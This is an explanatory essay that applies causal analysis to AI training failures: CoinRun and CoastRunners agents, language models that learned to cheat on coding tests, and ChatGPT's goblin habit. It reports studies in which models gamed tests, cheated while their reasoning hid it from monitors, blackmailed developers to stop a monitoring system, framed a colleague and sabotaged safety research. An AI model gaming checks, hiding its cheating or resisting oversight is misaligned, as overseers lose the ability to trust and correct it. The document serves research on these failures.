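In the version of CoinRun that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent starts at the left of each level. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the agent was good at getting there. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

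They also trained agents on mixtures of the two kinds of level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agents far less likely to run past it, and larger proportions helped more. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm (V-MPO instead of PPO) and a network with memory, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Their agents failed in the same way when the coin was always at the end of the training levels. When it could be anywhere in the last 20% of a training level, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level.

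An agent that only runs to the right will still bump into many coins, so a raw count of coins is misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that picked at random from three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent's small lead probably comes from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

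Shah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same agent with the coin made invisible. It earned nearly the same rewards as when the coin was visible, so seeing the coin made almost no difference to what it did. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed somewhat fewer coins than they estimated an agent that could not see them would miss, so the coin may have slightly attracted their agent.

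These are all averages over many levels, whereas a claim of actual causation is about a single run on one level. In more than half of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, the agent didn't fail, although its policy was the same as in the rest. To find out what caused it to miss the coin on a particular level, an investigator would have to run the retrained agent on that same level. A large drop in the overall miss rate shows that many misses would have become successes, but not which ones.

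### Causes as "this rather than that"

The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in 2005 that a statement of the form "c caused e" leaves out the alternatives to the cause and the effect. Weber and De Bal quote his full version as "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*", where C* and E* are sets of those alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, other philosophers have proposed versions that add an alternative only to the cause or only to the effect. Defenders of the traditional view hold that causation relates only a cause and an effect, and needs no alternatives.

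The Halpern–Pearl definition already compares the actual value with an alternative, but it allows any alternative that changes the outcome, which is too lenient for a reward function. Schaffer's version requires the analyst to specify both the alternative and what would have counted as a different outcome, and both choices matter in CoinRun.

### Changing the reward in CoinRun

Nobody appears to have published a contrastive analysis of CoinRun, so the verdicts below come from applying the but-for test to the experiments. The test uses the two-equation model, in which training turns a reward, a set of situations, an algorithm and a seed into a policy.

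Suppose first that the developers had supplied no reward. The algorithm would have had nothing to reinforce, so the agent would have kept moving more or less at random and would rarely have reached the end of a level. The coin reward, rather than no reward, therefore caused the agent to run to the end rather than wander. But a wandering agent would also have missed most of the coins. If the outcome is "missed the coin rather than collected it", the reward usually fails the test even against this extreme alternative. The reward explains the agent's competence at running, which is not the failure to be explained.

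Now suppose that the developers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level instead. Armstrong and colleagues write down both reward functions and note that they are equal on the training levels, since getting to the end there is the same thing as getting to the coin. It follows that training would have produced exactly the same agent. Both rewards give the same scores before the first update, so the algorithm makes the same change to the network. The two networks then act alike, meet the same situations and collect the same scores before the second update, and so on for all 200 million steps. In symbols, if R and R′ agree on every step that can occur under the training distribution D, then

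T(R, D, algorithm, seed) = T(R′, D, algorithm, seed)

So rewarding the agent for getting the coin rather than for reaching the end was not a cause of anything it did after training. This follows from the set-up without running the experiment, provided the episodes still end at the same moments.

A similar argument applies to other rewards. An agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks the end of the level can behave identically on every training level. If they do, any reward function that scores behaviour will give them the same total on those levels. A different reward might still have made training more likely to produce one or the other, perhaps by giving feedback earlier in the level.

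### Changing the levels or the learner

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies similar failures in other games, uses the term "distinguishing levels" for levels that separate the intended goal from its substitute. CoinRun's original training levels included none. When coins were placed randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent usually went for the coin. Training on the original levels rather than this mixture was therefore a but-for cause of the agent running past coins.

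The verdict also depends on which alternative training the original is compared with. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agent went to the corner even when they moved the cheese. They then retrained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. The agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though the corner had already become an unreliable guide to the cheese. The original mazes were therefore a cause of the failure compared with mazes where the cheese's position varied a lot, but apparently not compared with mazes where it varied a little.

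A full explanation must also cover why the CoinRun agent learned to run right, since seeking the coin would have earned as much reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn substitutes for the intended goal that are simpler to learn or provide more frequent feedback. One of their experiments shows that the rewards did not fully determine what was learned. Their algorithm trains two components on the same experience: an "actor" that chooses the moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor continued through it in all 114 runs that reached it, moving away from the place the critic rated highest. The same rewards on the same levels had produced one component that favoured the wall and another that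 favoured moving right.

This makes the learner's biases a plausible cause, but most of the alternatives researchers have tried did not change the outcome. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds, so using one of those seeds rather than another was not a cause. Shah and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the network, and their agents also ran past the coin, so using the original learner rather than theirs was not a cause either.

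Armstrong and colleagues got a better result with a proprietary method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After ordinary training, the ACE agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward there, and produced two guesses at the reward function. The researchers envisage a person choosing between the guesses by looking at two pictures. With the right guess selected, and further training on levels with moved coins, the agent collected 71.70% of coins. A version that pursued both guesses, with no human choice, collected 65.42%. These agents differed from the standard one both in their algorithm and in the levels they had seen. The experiment therefore shows that the combination made a difference, but not how much of that difference was due to the algorithm.

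Newer work on mazes suggests that a learner's bias should not be described too broadly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then offered each agent a choice between two objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line had the opposite preference, although both studies used convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images. The particular shapes and colours used may explain the difference, since Brown and Young's agents were drawn most to crosses among the shapes and least to black among the colours.

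Brown and Young also trained most of the agents on two goals, one after the other. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, and when the goals shared a colour or a shape, reversing their order could change the agent's final preference. An investigator could therefore also compare the actual training with the same training in a different order, keeping every reward and maze unchanged.

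### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners. Most people would think the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI used the points as the reward, assuming they would reflect success in the race.

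The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% more than human players, and it scored more than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) classes the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps on the way to a goal, which can change the best policy unless it is "potential-based". In a potential-based scheme, the designers give each position a value, and the agent earns the change in value whenever it moves. If a boat goes from A to B to C and back to A, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, it earns

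(B − A) + (C − B) + (A − C) = 0

Circling earns nothing under such a scheme, but in CoastRunners every lap of the lagoon earned three more targets' worth of points.

Compared with no reward, the points were a cause of the circling in CoastRunners, just as the coin reward was a cause of the running in CoinRun. Comparing each with a reward for finishing is more useful, and it gives different results for the two games. In CoinRun, the coin reward and a reward for reaching the end favor the same behavior throughout training. In CoastRunners, they favor different behavior during training, because circling in the lagoon scores more points but would earn nothing from a reward for finishing. An agent trained to finish the race would probably not have circled.

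OpenAI did not report such an experiment. It suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. No one seems to have since published results from retraining the agent on the game.

The nearest substitute is a miniature "boat race" that Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built in *AI Safety Gridworlds* to reproduce the problem. The agent moves around a ring of eight cells, four of which contain arrows pointing clockwise. Each step costs 1 point, and entering an arrow cell clockwise earns 3. A hidden score measures net progress around the ring. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, trained ten agents on the hidden score, and all ten learned to go round the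 track. They state, without giving figures, that an agent trained on the points learns to exploit them by stepping on and off a single arrow. In this game, then, rewarding points rather than progress seems to have been a cause of the failure. Rewarding progress was not enough by itself, because agents that gave too little weight to later rewards failed to learn to go round.

In the miniature, the exploit earns the same number of points as the intended behaviour, whereas in the CoastRunners lagoon it earned more. A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, which gives 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. Moving on and off one arrow for eight steps enters it four times and also gives 4 points. Huang and colleagues illustrate the tie by gradually altering the networks of the ten well-behaved agents so that they behaved as differently as possible without losing points. Three ended up stepping on and off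 one arrow and making no net progress.

When two behaviours score the same, which one appears can depend on the learner. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on the boat race without training them on it. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got stuck on one arrow, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. Their average scores for real progress were 12.66 and 48.42. The points were the same for both, so the difference must come from the models. A third model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored −9.06 without an instruction to complete laps and 21.96 with one. Leaving out the instruction was therefore a cause of some of its trouble, though even with the instruction it did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without it. In CoastRunners, where circling does score more, a better learner would if anything be more likely to find the lagoon.

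The shape of the course mattered as well. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that the agent would "likely not" have learned to circle if the targets had been in slightly different places or there had been no lagoon. They conclude that one cannot analyse a reward function apart from its environment. This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute.

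### The comparisons that separate the two failures

The table gives the but-for verdict on whatever the alternative replaces.

| Alternative | CoinRun | CoastRunners |
|---|---|---|
| No reward at all | A cause of running to the end, but usually not of missing the coin | A cause of circling, but probably not of failing to finish |
| A reward for reaching the end of the level, or for finishing the race | Not a cause, since training would be identical | Probably a cause; tested only in the miniature |
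| Extra training levels with the same reward | A cause, compared with 2% random coins | Probably not a cause, since circling would still score more |
| A different layout throughout training | A cause, since more random coins helped more | Probably a cause; untested |
| Another seed | Not a cause, for the seeds tried | No published test |
| Another learner | Not a cause, compared with Shah and colleagues' learner; unclear for ACE | No published test |

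Only the second and third rows clearly separate the cases. Changing the reward probably matters only for the boat, while adding levels matters for the coin but probably not for the boat. In the first row, which is the comparison people have in mind when they say an agent "just did what it was rewarded for", the answer is the same for both.

As the fourth row shows, a different course would probably have prevented the boat's failure too, so it is too simple to say that CoastRunners had a reward problem and CoinRun had a data problem. But the different course would have worked by removing the opportunity to circle, whereas the randomly placed coins gave the CoinRun agent experience it had lacked.

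### Does the choice of comparison decide the verdict?

One objection is that an analyst can get any verdict by choosing the right alternative. An analyst could blame CoinRun's reward by comparing it with no reward, or clear it by comparing it with a reward for reaching the end. The analysis would then only justify an opinion the analyst already held.

This is partly right, but choosing an alternative only determines which question is being asked, and answering it still takes evidence. Before Langosco and colleagues ran the experiment, nobody could have been sure that 2% would be enough. Anyone who expected slightly more varied mazes to fix the cheese-seeking agent would have been wrong. The risk is that an analyst reports the answer without the alternative, so that "the reward was not the cause" seems to apply to every possible reward. The analyst must also decide which question to ask, and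 there are two possible standards for this besides ranking the alternatives by how normal they are.

One standard is the intended task, where the analyst compares the actual reward with a reward for exactly what the developers wanted, such as finishing the race in CoastRunners. In CoinRun, the actual reward already seems to be the right one, which gives the usual verdict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, calls the goal correctly specified because the agent receives a reward if and only if it collects the coin.

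On the training levels, though, the agent also received a reward if and only if it reached the end. The coin is the better description of the reward only because of what the program would have done on levels that never came up. Suppose one developer wants an agent to collect coins and another wants an agent to run to the right. Each writes the appropriate reward function, and both use the original levels and the same seed. They get identical agents. When the coin moves, the first developer has a failure and the second has a success. The developers' intentions determine whether there is a failure to explain, but they can't explain why the agent runs right. Langosco and colleagues describe the link between situations and rewards in CoinRun as underspecified, which fits better than calling the reward simply correct.

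Rewarding the intended task directly can also fail. Dharna and colleagues discuss NetHack, a dungeon game so difficult that agents almost never win. A reward only for winning gives them nothing to learn from, so researchers commonly use the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Compared with a reward for winning, the score caused the agents to kill monsters rather than flounder, but it did not cause them to lose, because they would have lost anyway. A reward for finishing CoastRunners might have had the same drawback if an untrained boat hardly ever reached the finish.

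The other standard compares the actual training with the repairs that were available. For CoinRun, moving a few coins is easy and works, so it makes sense to cite the training levels as the cause. OpenAI was using an existing game and could have changed the reward more easily than the course, so the reward is the natural cause to cite. The game's designers could have moved the targets, and might reasonably cite the course instead. This standard can produce several causes at once, and the list can grow when someone invents a new method, as ACE shows. Neither is a serious drawback when deciding what to change, but the growing list is a drawback when assigning blame, because a repair that nobody knew about at the time would count against the developers.

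Whichever standard they prefer, investigators can often score the good and bad behaviour on the training situations without training another model. In CoinRun, the two behaviours can tie under any reward function, so only different levels could have made seeking the coin score higher. In CoastRunners, circling scores higher than finishing however many levels the developers add, so only a different reward or a different course could have reversed that order. This check doesn't show what a different training run would have produced.

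## A language model that cheated on coding tests: changing one part of training at a time

Retraining a large language model costs far more than retraining an agent in a maze, but three groups have now done it to study the same failure. The first group worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained language models on coding tasks from the company's own reinforcement learning. A program earned reward if it passed automatic tests, but the tests had loopholes. The models learned to pass them without solving the problems, which researchers call reward hacking. In situations unrelated to the tests, the models then reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, and sabotaged research on AI safety. Researchers call this pattern, in which narrow training leads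 to broad misbehaviour, "emergent misalignment".

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three changes that reduced the wider misbehaviour: preventing the cheating, making the model's safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Jose and Stastny (2026) say in *Shallow Beliefs* that the last worked most reliably.

Outsiders cannot rerun Anthropic's training because they don't have Claude's weights or the details of how the company trained it. Golechha, Black and Bloom say this is why they rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a March 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute. Jose and Stastny, at Redwood Research, later did the same with a different model and got clearer results.

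### Patching the tests or changing the prompt

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 103 coding problems. They had deliberately made the tests wrong, so a correct program would fail them. The prompt included hints about the loopholes. Training lasted only 24 updates, and by the end the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

The measure of wider misbehaviour was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another AI system tried to draw out bad behaviour. The ninth came from a scenario in which the model could use blackmail to stop its developers installing a monitoring system, and the tenth from one in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role.

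With no precautions, the average rose at about the time a model began to cheat, and the cheating models finished between 0.25 and 0.36. Patching the loopholes kept the average low. So did leaving them open and adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. Models trained with this line still learned to cheat, but they scored about the same on wider misbehaviour as models that never learned to cheat.

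None of these researchers applies a definition of actual causation to the results, so the following model is an extrapolation from them. It treats misbehaviour as something that either happens or doesn't, and has two equations:

cheats = tests are exploitable

misbehaves elsewhere = cheats and the prompt gives no permission

In the original training, the tests were exploitable and the prompt gave no permission to exploit them, so the model misbehaved. If either fact had been different, it would not have. Both are therefore but-for causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The case has the same structure as the wet forest that needed two matches to burn. It is correct to attribute the misbehavior to the reward or to the framing, and neither the but-for test nor the Halpern–Pearl definition ranks one above the other.

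The two causes do come apart when the outcome is the cheating itself:

| Change to the training | Did the model still learn to cheat? | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Rose |
| Loopholes patched | No | Stayed low |
| Permission in the training prompt | Yes | Stayed low |

A developer who wants working code as well as a well-behaved model has a reason to fix the tests first, since permitting the cheating does not reduce it. This reason depends on the developer's goals, which do not change the causal verdict on the wider misbehaviour.

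The list of causes could also be longer. Golechha and colleagues trained two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, on documents describing the loopholes and then on exploitable coding problems. Both models learned to cheat only when the prompt also included hints about the loopholes. For those models, the hints were therefore a but-for cause of the cheating and of anything that resulted only from it.

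If patching the loopholes left the tests wrong, honest programs would still have failed, and the model would have had almost nothing to learn from. The experiment would then compare rewarding cheating with rewarding almost nothing, which is a weaker test than comparing it with rewarding good code. Golechha and colleagues used problems that were very hard but that a model could solve honestly. One of their models drifted slightly towards misbehaviour even when trained with the loopholes closed. Someone who compared the model only before and after training would have attributed this drift to the cheating as well.

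### The same permission, given earlier

The model may have misbehaved because it regarded cheating as wrong, and so came to see itself as a wrongdoer. Golechha and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which a model generalizes from doing bad things to being a bad model. If so, permission to cheat would work by changing whether the model regards cheating as wrong.

Jose and Stastny tested a closely related idea. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents, such as articles explaining that cheating helps developers find and fix faults in their tests, and trained the model on them before reinforcement learning. The documents seemed to work. When questioned, the model spoke well of cheating, held to this view when challenged, and approved more of its own cheating programs. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that had never seen the documents. The four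 runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

"The framing" is therefore too vague to identify as a cause. Leaving permission out of the training prompt was a cause of the wider misbehaviour, but leaving out the documents was not, because including them made the result worse. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misalignment, and that this outweighed their reassuring message. In a further experiment, they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical stances, and the models that learned to cheat adopted those stances. They conclude that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one.

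The evidence for inoculation prompting is less consistent than the table suggests. Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the training prompt and found no clear benefit from permission. In their blackmail and framing scenarios, the models that misbehaved most had been trained with inoculation prompts. But they trained only one model per prompt, and their results varied widely between runs. Jose and Stastny's five runs per condition are better evidence, at least for the model they used, but one of their permissive prompts worked unreliably on the models that had read the documents. According to a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, it may be hard to predict which prompts will work, and longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

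### From an average to a single run

One retrained model is rarely enough to show what a different reward or prompt would have produced. Jose and Stastny's three conditions without the documents took at least fifteen training runs. Testing all 128 combinations of seven two-way choices five times each would take 640 runs. This is feasible when each run lasts 24 updates, but no developer will do it for a production model that took months to train.

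Even a large set of runs mainly supports the general claim that rewarding cheating tends to make this model misbehave more widely. For the one run that produced a released model, the question is what a run with the same seed but a different reward would have produced.

Averages put limits on the answer. Suppose developers train ten models on exploitable tests, each with its own seed, and six misbehave. They then retrain with the same ten seeds on patched tests, and two misbehave. At most two of the original six would have misbehaved anyway, so the exploitable tests were a but-for cause in at least four of them. If the released model was one of the six and nothing else sets it apart, there is at least a two-in-three chance that the tests were a cause of its misbehaviour. In general, if a share p of models misbehaves with the original training and a smaller share q misbehaves with the alternative,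 the chance is at least

(p − q) / p

When p and q are equal, this lower limit is 0 and we can conclude almost nothing from the averages. If five models misbehave under each version of the tests, they may be the same five, in which case the choice of tests made no difference to whether any model misbehaved. But they could also be five different models each time, in which case the exploitable tests caused misbehaviour in five models and prevented it in the other five.

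Something like this may have happened in Golechha and colleagues' experiments. After training on the documents about loopholes, two runs of Olmo-7B, a small model, framed the colleague in 65% and 39% of trials. With hints added to the prompt, the figures were 44% and 71%. The average rose only from 52% to 57.5%, but if the runs labelled 1 and 2 used the same seeds in both set-ups, the rate fell by 21 points for one seed and rose by 32 for the other.

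We can infer more about an individual run when the two groups' results do not overlap. All four of Jose and Stastny's runs with the reassuring documents scored higher than all five without them. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together, hence their probability of 0.008. If "failure" means a score above 0.365, every run with the documents failed and no run without them did. The lower limit is then 1, though this is uncertain with only nine runs.

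Retraining with the same seed does not reliably remove the need to average over training runs, because once two models start to behave differently, they write different programs and learn from different results. The same random numbers then apply to different choices, and the outcome can depend on trivial details of how the training software uses them. Investigators can sometimes replay a working agent's recorded run with one action changed, but a training run has no single action of that kind to change.

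### The outcome has to be chosen too

An investigator must also decide what to count as the failure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During this small run, which was not part of any production model, words associated with cheating became 61% rarer. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of cheating it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair count, then for every 100 instances of cheating at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. An investigator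 who measured only talk of cheating would have thought the penalty had reduced cheating. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably a but-for cause of the drop in talk. The 26% rise is weaker evidence that the penalty caused more cheating, because it compares the start of one run with its end, and models often cheat more as this kind of training goes on.

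Silent cheating can also arise without a penalty on the reasoning. Golechha and colleagues saw it when they penalized a model for drifting too far from its starting point, a common precaution in reinforcement learning. The model's written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem, but the model then cheated. They also found less misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself in these runs, but warn that reasoning that doesn't mention cheating may make misbehaviour harder to detect.

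The safety training in Anthropic's experiment raises the same problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved as an agent. More varied training did better, so the narrowness of the safety training was a cause of "misbehaved as an agent". It was not a cause of "misbehaved in conversation", because that did not happen. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. An investigator who finds that a change to training removed the failure has to ask whether the failure would reappear in a different test.

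### Estimating the effect of a skipped stage

Because retraining is so expensive, the estimates that Zhang and colleagues make from training records are an appealing substitute. For a training stage S and an input x, the quantity they estimate, called the estimand, is

effect of S = γ(x, θ) − γ(x, θ without S)

Here θ is the model's final parameters, and "θ without S" is the parameters it would have had if training had skipped only the updates in S. The function γ measures performance, for example by the log probability the model gives to a particular answer.

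The method starts with a single update. If training had skipped it, the parameters would have stayed where they were, so the immediate difference is exactly the change that the update made. The next update would then have started from a slightly different place and moved the parameters by a slightly different amount. That amount depends on how steeply the error curves around the model's position. For one parameter and the simplest training algorithm,

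next difference ≈ (1 − learning rate × curvature) × current difference

Suppose an update moved a parameter by 0.5, and the learning rate times the curvature is 0.1. Each later update then shrinks the difference by a tenth, leaving about 0.17 after ten updates. If the curvature is negative, the difference grows instead.

In a real network, every parameter has its own difference, and a large matrix replaces the single curvature. Zhang and colleagues also allow for momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones, and for weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards 0. They carry the differences forward to the end of training, multiply each one by the sensitivity of γ to that parameter, and add up the results. The differences don't depend on the input, so the researchers can compute them once and use them for any later question about the model's behaviour. A stage's score,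 which they call its accountability score, is the sum of the scores of its updates.

The researchers first tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They removed every picture of the digit 4 from a set of handwritten digits, then put one back in a single training update. The method gave that update a high score for its contribution to the model's ability to recognize 4s. It gave negative scores to updates with mislabelled pictures.

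In the experiment on toxic comments, the misleading association was already in the data, as it was in a set of face photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on these photographs to recognize blond hair and scored each of ten training stages by how much it helped the model predict gender. As expected, retraining without the two highest-scoring stages reduced the model's average log-likelihood for gender by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage increased it by 0.086.

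Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on data that included poisoned pictures, which teach it to respond to a hidden trigger. The method's scores distinguished the poisoned batches less well when every batch contained some of these pictures than when they were concentrated in a few batches. The method also needs a detailed record of the training run, and the researchers leave open whether it can work for the largest models. They warn against treating a score as definitive evidence that an individual was at fault, since one stage may reflect many people's earlier choices.

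The calculation has a further limitation for the coding models, because it traces the effect of skipping an update through the batches of data that training actually used. In reinforcement learning, a model that had skipped an early update would have written different programs and so would have had different data to learn from, which the formula does not account for. The score for the whole stage also could not separate the two but-for causes, because skipping the reinforcement learning removes both the exploitable tests and the unpermissive prompt.

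### Two stages that were each enough

Adding up the effects of single updates also fails when two stages overdetermine the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues calculate an update's effect, they assume that all the other updates took place. Each stage's effect is therefore 0, and so is the sum, even though skipping both stages would have prevented the outcome.

An invented example with numbers shows that a more precise calculation of the same kind does not help. Suppose that the probability of the bad behaviour depends on a single quantity z through the standard S-shaped curve

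probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Before the two stages z is −5, and each stage adds 10.

| Stages carried out | z | Probability of the bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5 | 0.007 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.993 |
| Both | 15 | 0.9999997 |

The two stages together raised the probability by 0.993. But the estimate starts from the trained model, where z is 15 and the curve is almost flat. The slope there is about 0.0000003, so each stage scores 10 times that, or 0.000003, and the pair scores 0.000006. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future work could include higher-order terms, which account for the curve's bend. In this example, adding the second-order terms raises the estimate only to about 0.00007.

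When the behaviour needs both stages, the error goes the other way and the sum of their effects is too large. Skipping either stage would prevent the behaviour, so each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 2, but skipping both also has an effect of only 1. The exploitable tests and the missing permission have this structure, so even if someone measured each effect exactly, the sum would be twice the effect of changing both.

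The error comes from summing the scores of individual stages. The estimand itself allows for joint causes, because Zhang and colleagues define S as any set of updates, which can include two stages at once. Retraining without both stages would show that they were jointly a cause, just as the two matches are under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition. But it is hard to know which stages to remove together. A run with ten stages has 45 pairs, and when two stages are each sufficient, the individual scores don't indicate which pair to try.

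## ChatGPT's goblins: one habit with two routes into the model

OpenAI's models are probably a real case in which two sources in training may each have been enough to produce the same behaviour, frequent mentions of goblins. OpenAI's April 2026 post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from*, reports that the company's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After that model's launch, "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common, which the company didn't find especially alarming. The increase was much bigger with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users complained of seeing the word "goblin" in "almost every conversation".

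The mentions clustered in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Choosing it added a system prompt, a set of instructions placed at the start of the conversation, which described a mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage this personality, and that reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures.

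OpenAI is probably right that the reward started the habit. But the next model, GPT-5.5, never shipped with the Nerdy personality, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI attributes this to training new models on text that earlier models wrote.

### How good the evidence is

Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the average Nerdy response had

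(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many mentions as the average response without the personality. OpenAI argues that a general fashion for the word on the internet would have spread more evenly, which seems right. The concentration does not single out the reward, though. Nerdy responses also had a different system prompt, and probably different users, since people who want a nerdy mentor may talk more about fantasy games. A request for playful language might draw some goblins out of a model that nobody had ever rewarded for them.

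To audit the rewards, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward favoured outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. The model produced these outputs during training, so the preference could affect the policy.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that fits 76.2% is 21, with 16 showing the preference. If the reward had no tendency either way and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would show the preference only about 1.3% of the time. But OpenAI singled out the Nerdy reward because it stood out among an unstated number of others, which makes a chance result more likely.

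The outputs may also have differed in more than a word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Deleting the creature from each answer and scoring it again would have shown whether the reward favored the word itself or the playful style, but OpenAI reports no such test. The reward would have reinforced goblins in either case, but the distinction matters for the repair, because a reward for playfulness in general might reinforce some other verbal tic once the goblins were gone.

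None of this explains why ChatGPT also mentioned goblins to users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both. Since the reward applied only with the prompt, the company concluded that the habit had transferred to responses without it. This evidence supports transfer but does not prove it, because another influence that favoured the words in both settings would have produced the same pattern.

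The figures for released models are less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky, 265% under Friendly and 64% under the default personality, and fell under Efficient and Professional. The habit clearly did not reach all users equally. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's parallel, because these figures compare two finished models in use, while OpenAI's come from samples taken during training.

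When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins dropped. This was an intervention on the prompts users could choose, made after the model had been trained. If the responses that would have been Nerdy had instead mentioned goblins at the same rate as the others, mentions per response would have fallen by about 66%, whatever had originally caused the habit. The drop is therefore good evidence that the Nerdy prompt was a but-for cause of many individual mentions, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that the reward caused the habit.

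OpenAI later intervened on training by removing the reward and filtering creature words out of the training data, but it published no results that separate the effects of these changes. It also did not publish a comparison with a model retrained without the reward and otherwise unchanged, which is the test that the groups studying coding models were able to run.

### Goblins in small models

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest controlled experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taking the idea from OpenAI's case. They fine-tuned small open models to work the word "goblin" into their answers under one fixed system prompt, then tested them under other prompts. How far the habit spread depended greatly on the training prompt. When it was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread to nearly all the other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under the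 training prompt and in 50.5% on average under the rest. When the training prompt was a persona named Playful Mentor, the gap between that prompt and the others was 61.9 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by supposing that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. On this account, training under a prompt that keeps the model close to its default state changes the shared persona, so the new habit spreads. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default position. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, a greater distance correlated with a more contained habit (0.72 for one model family and 0.59 for the other).

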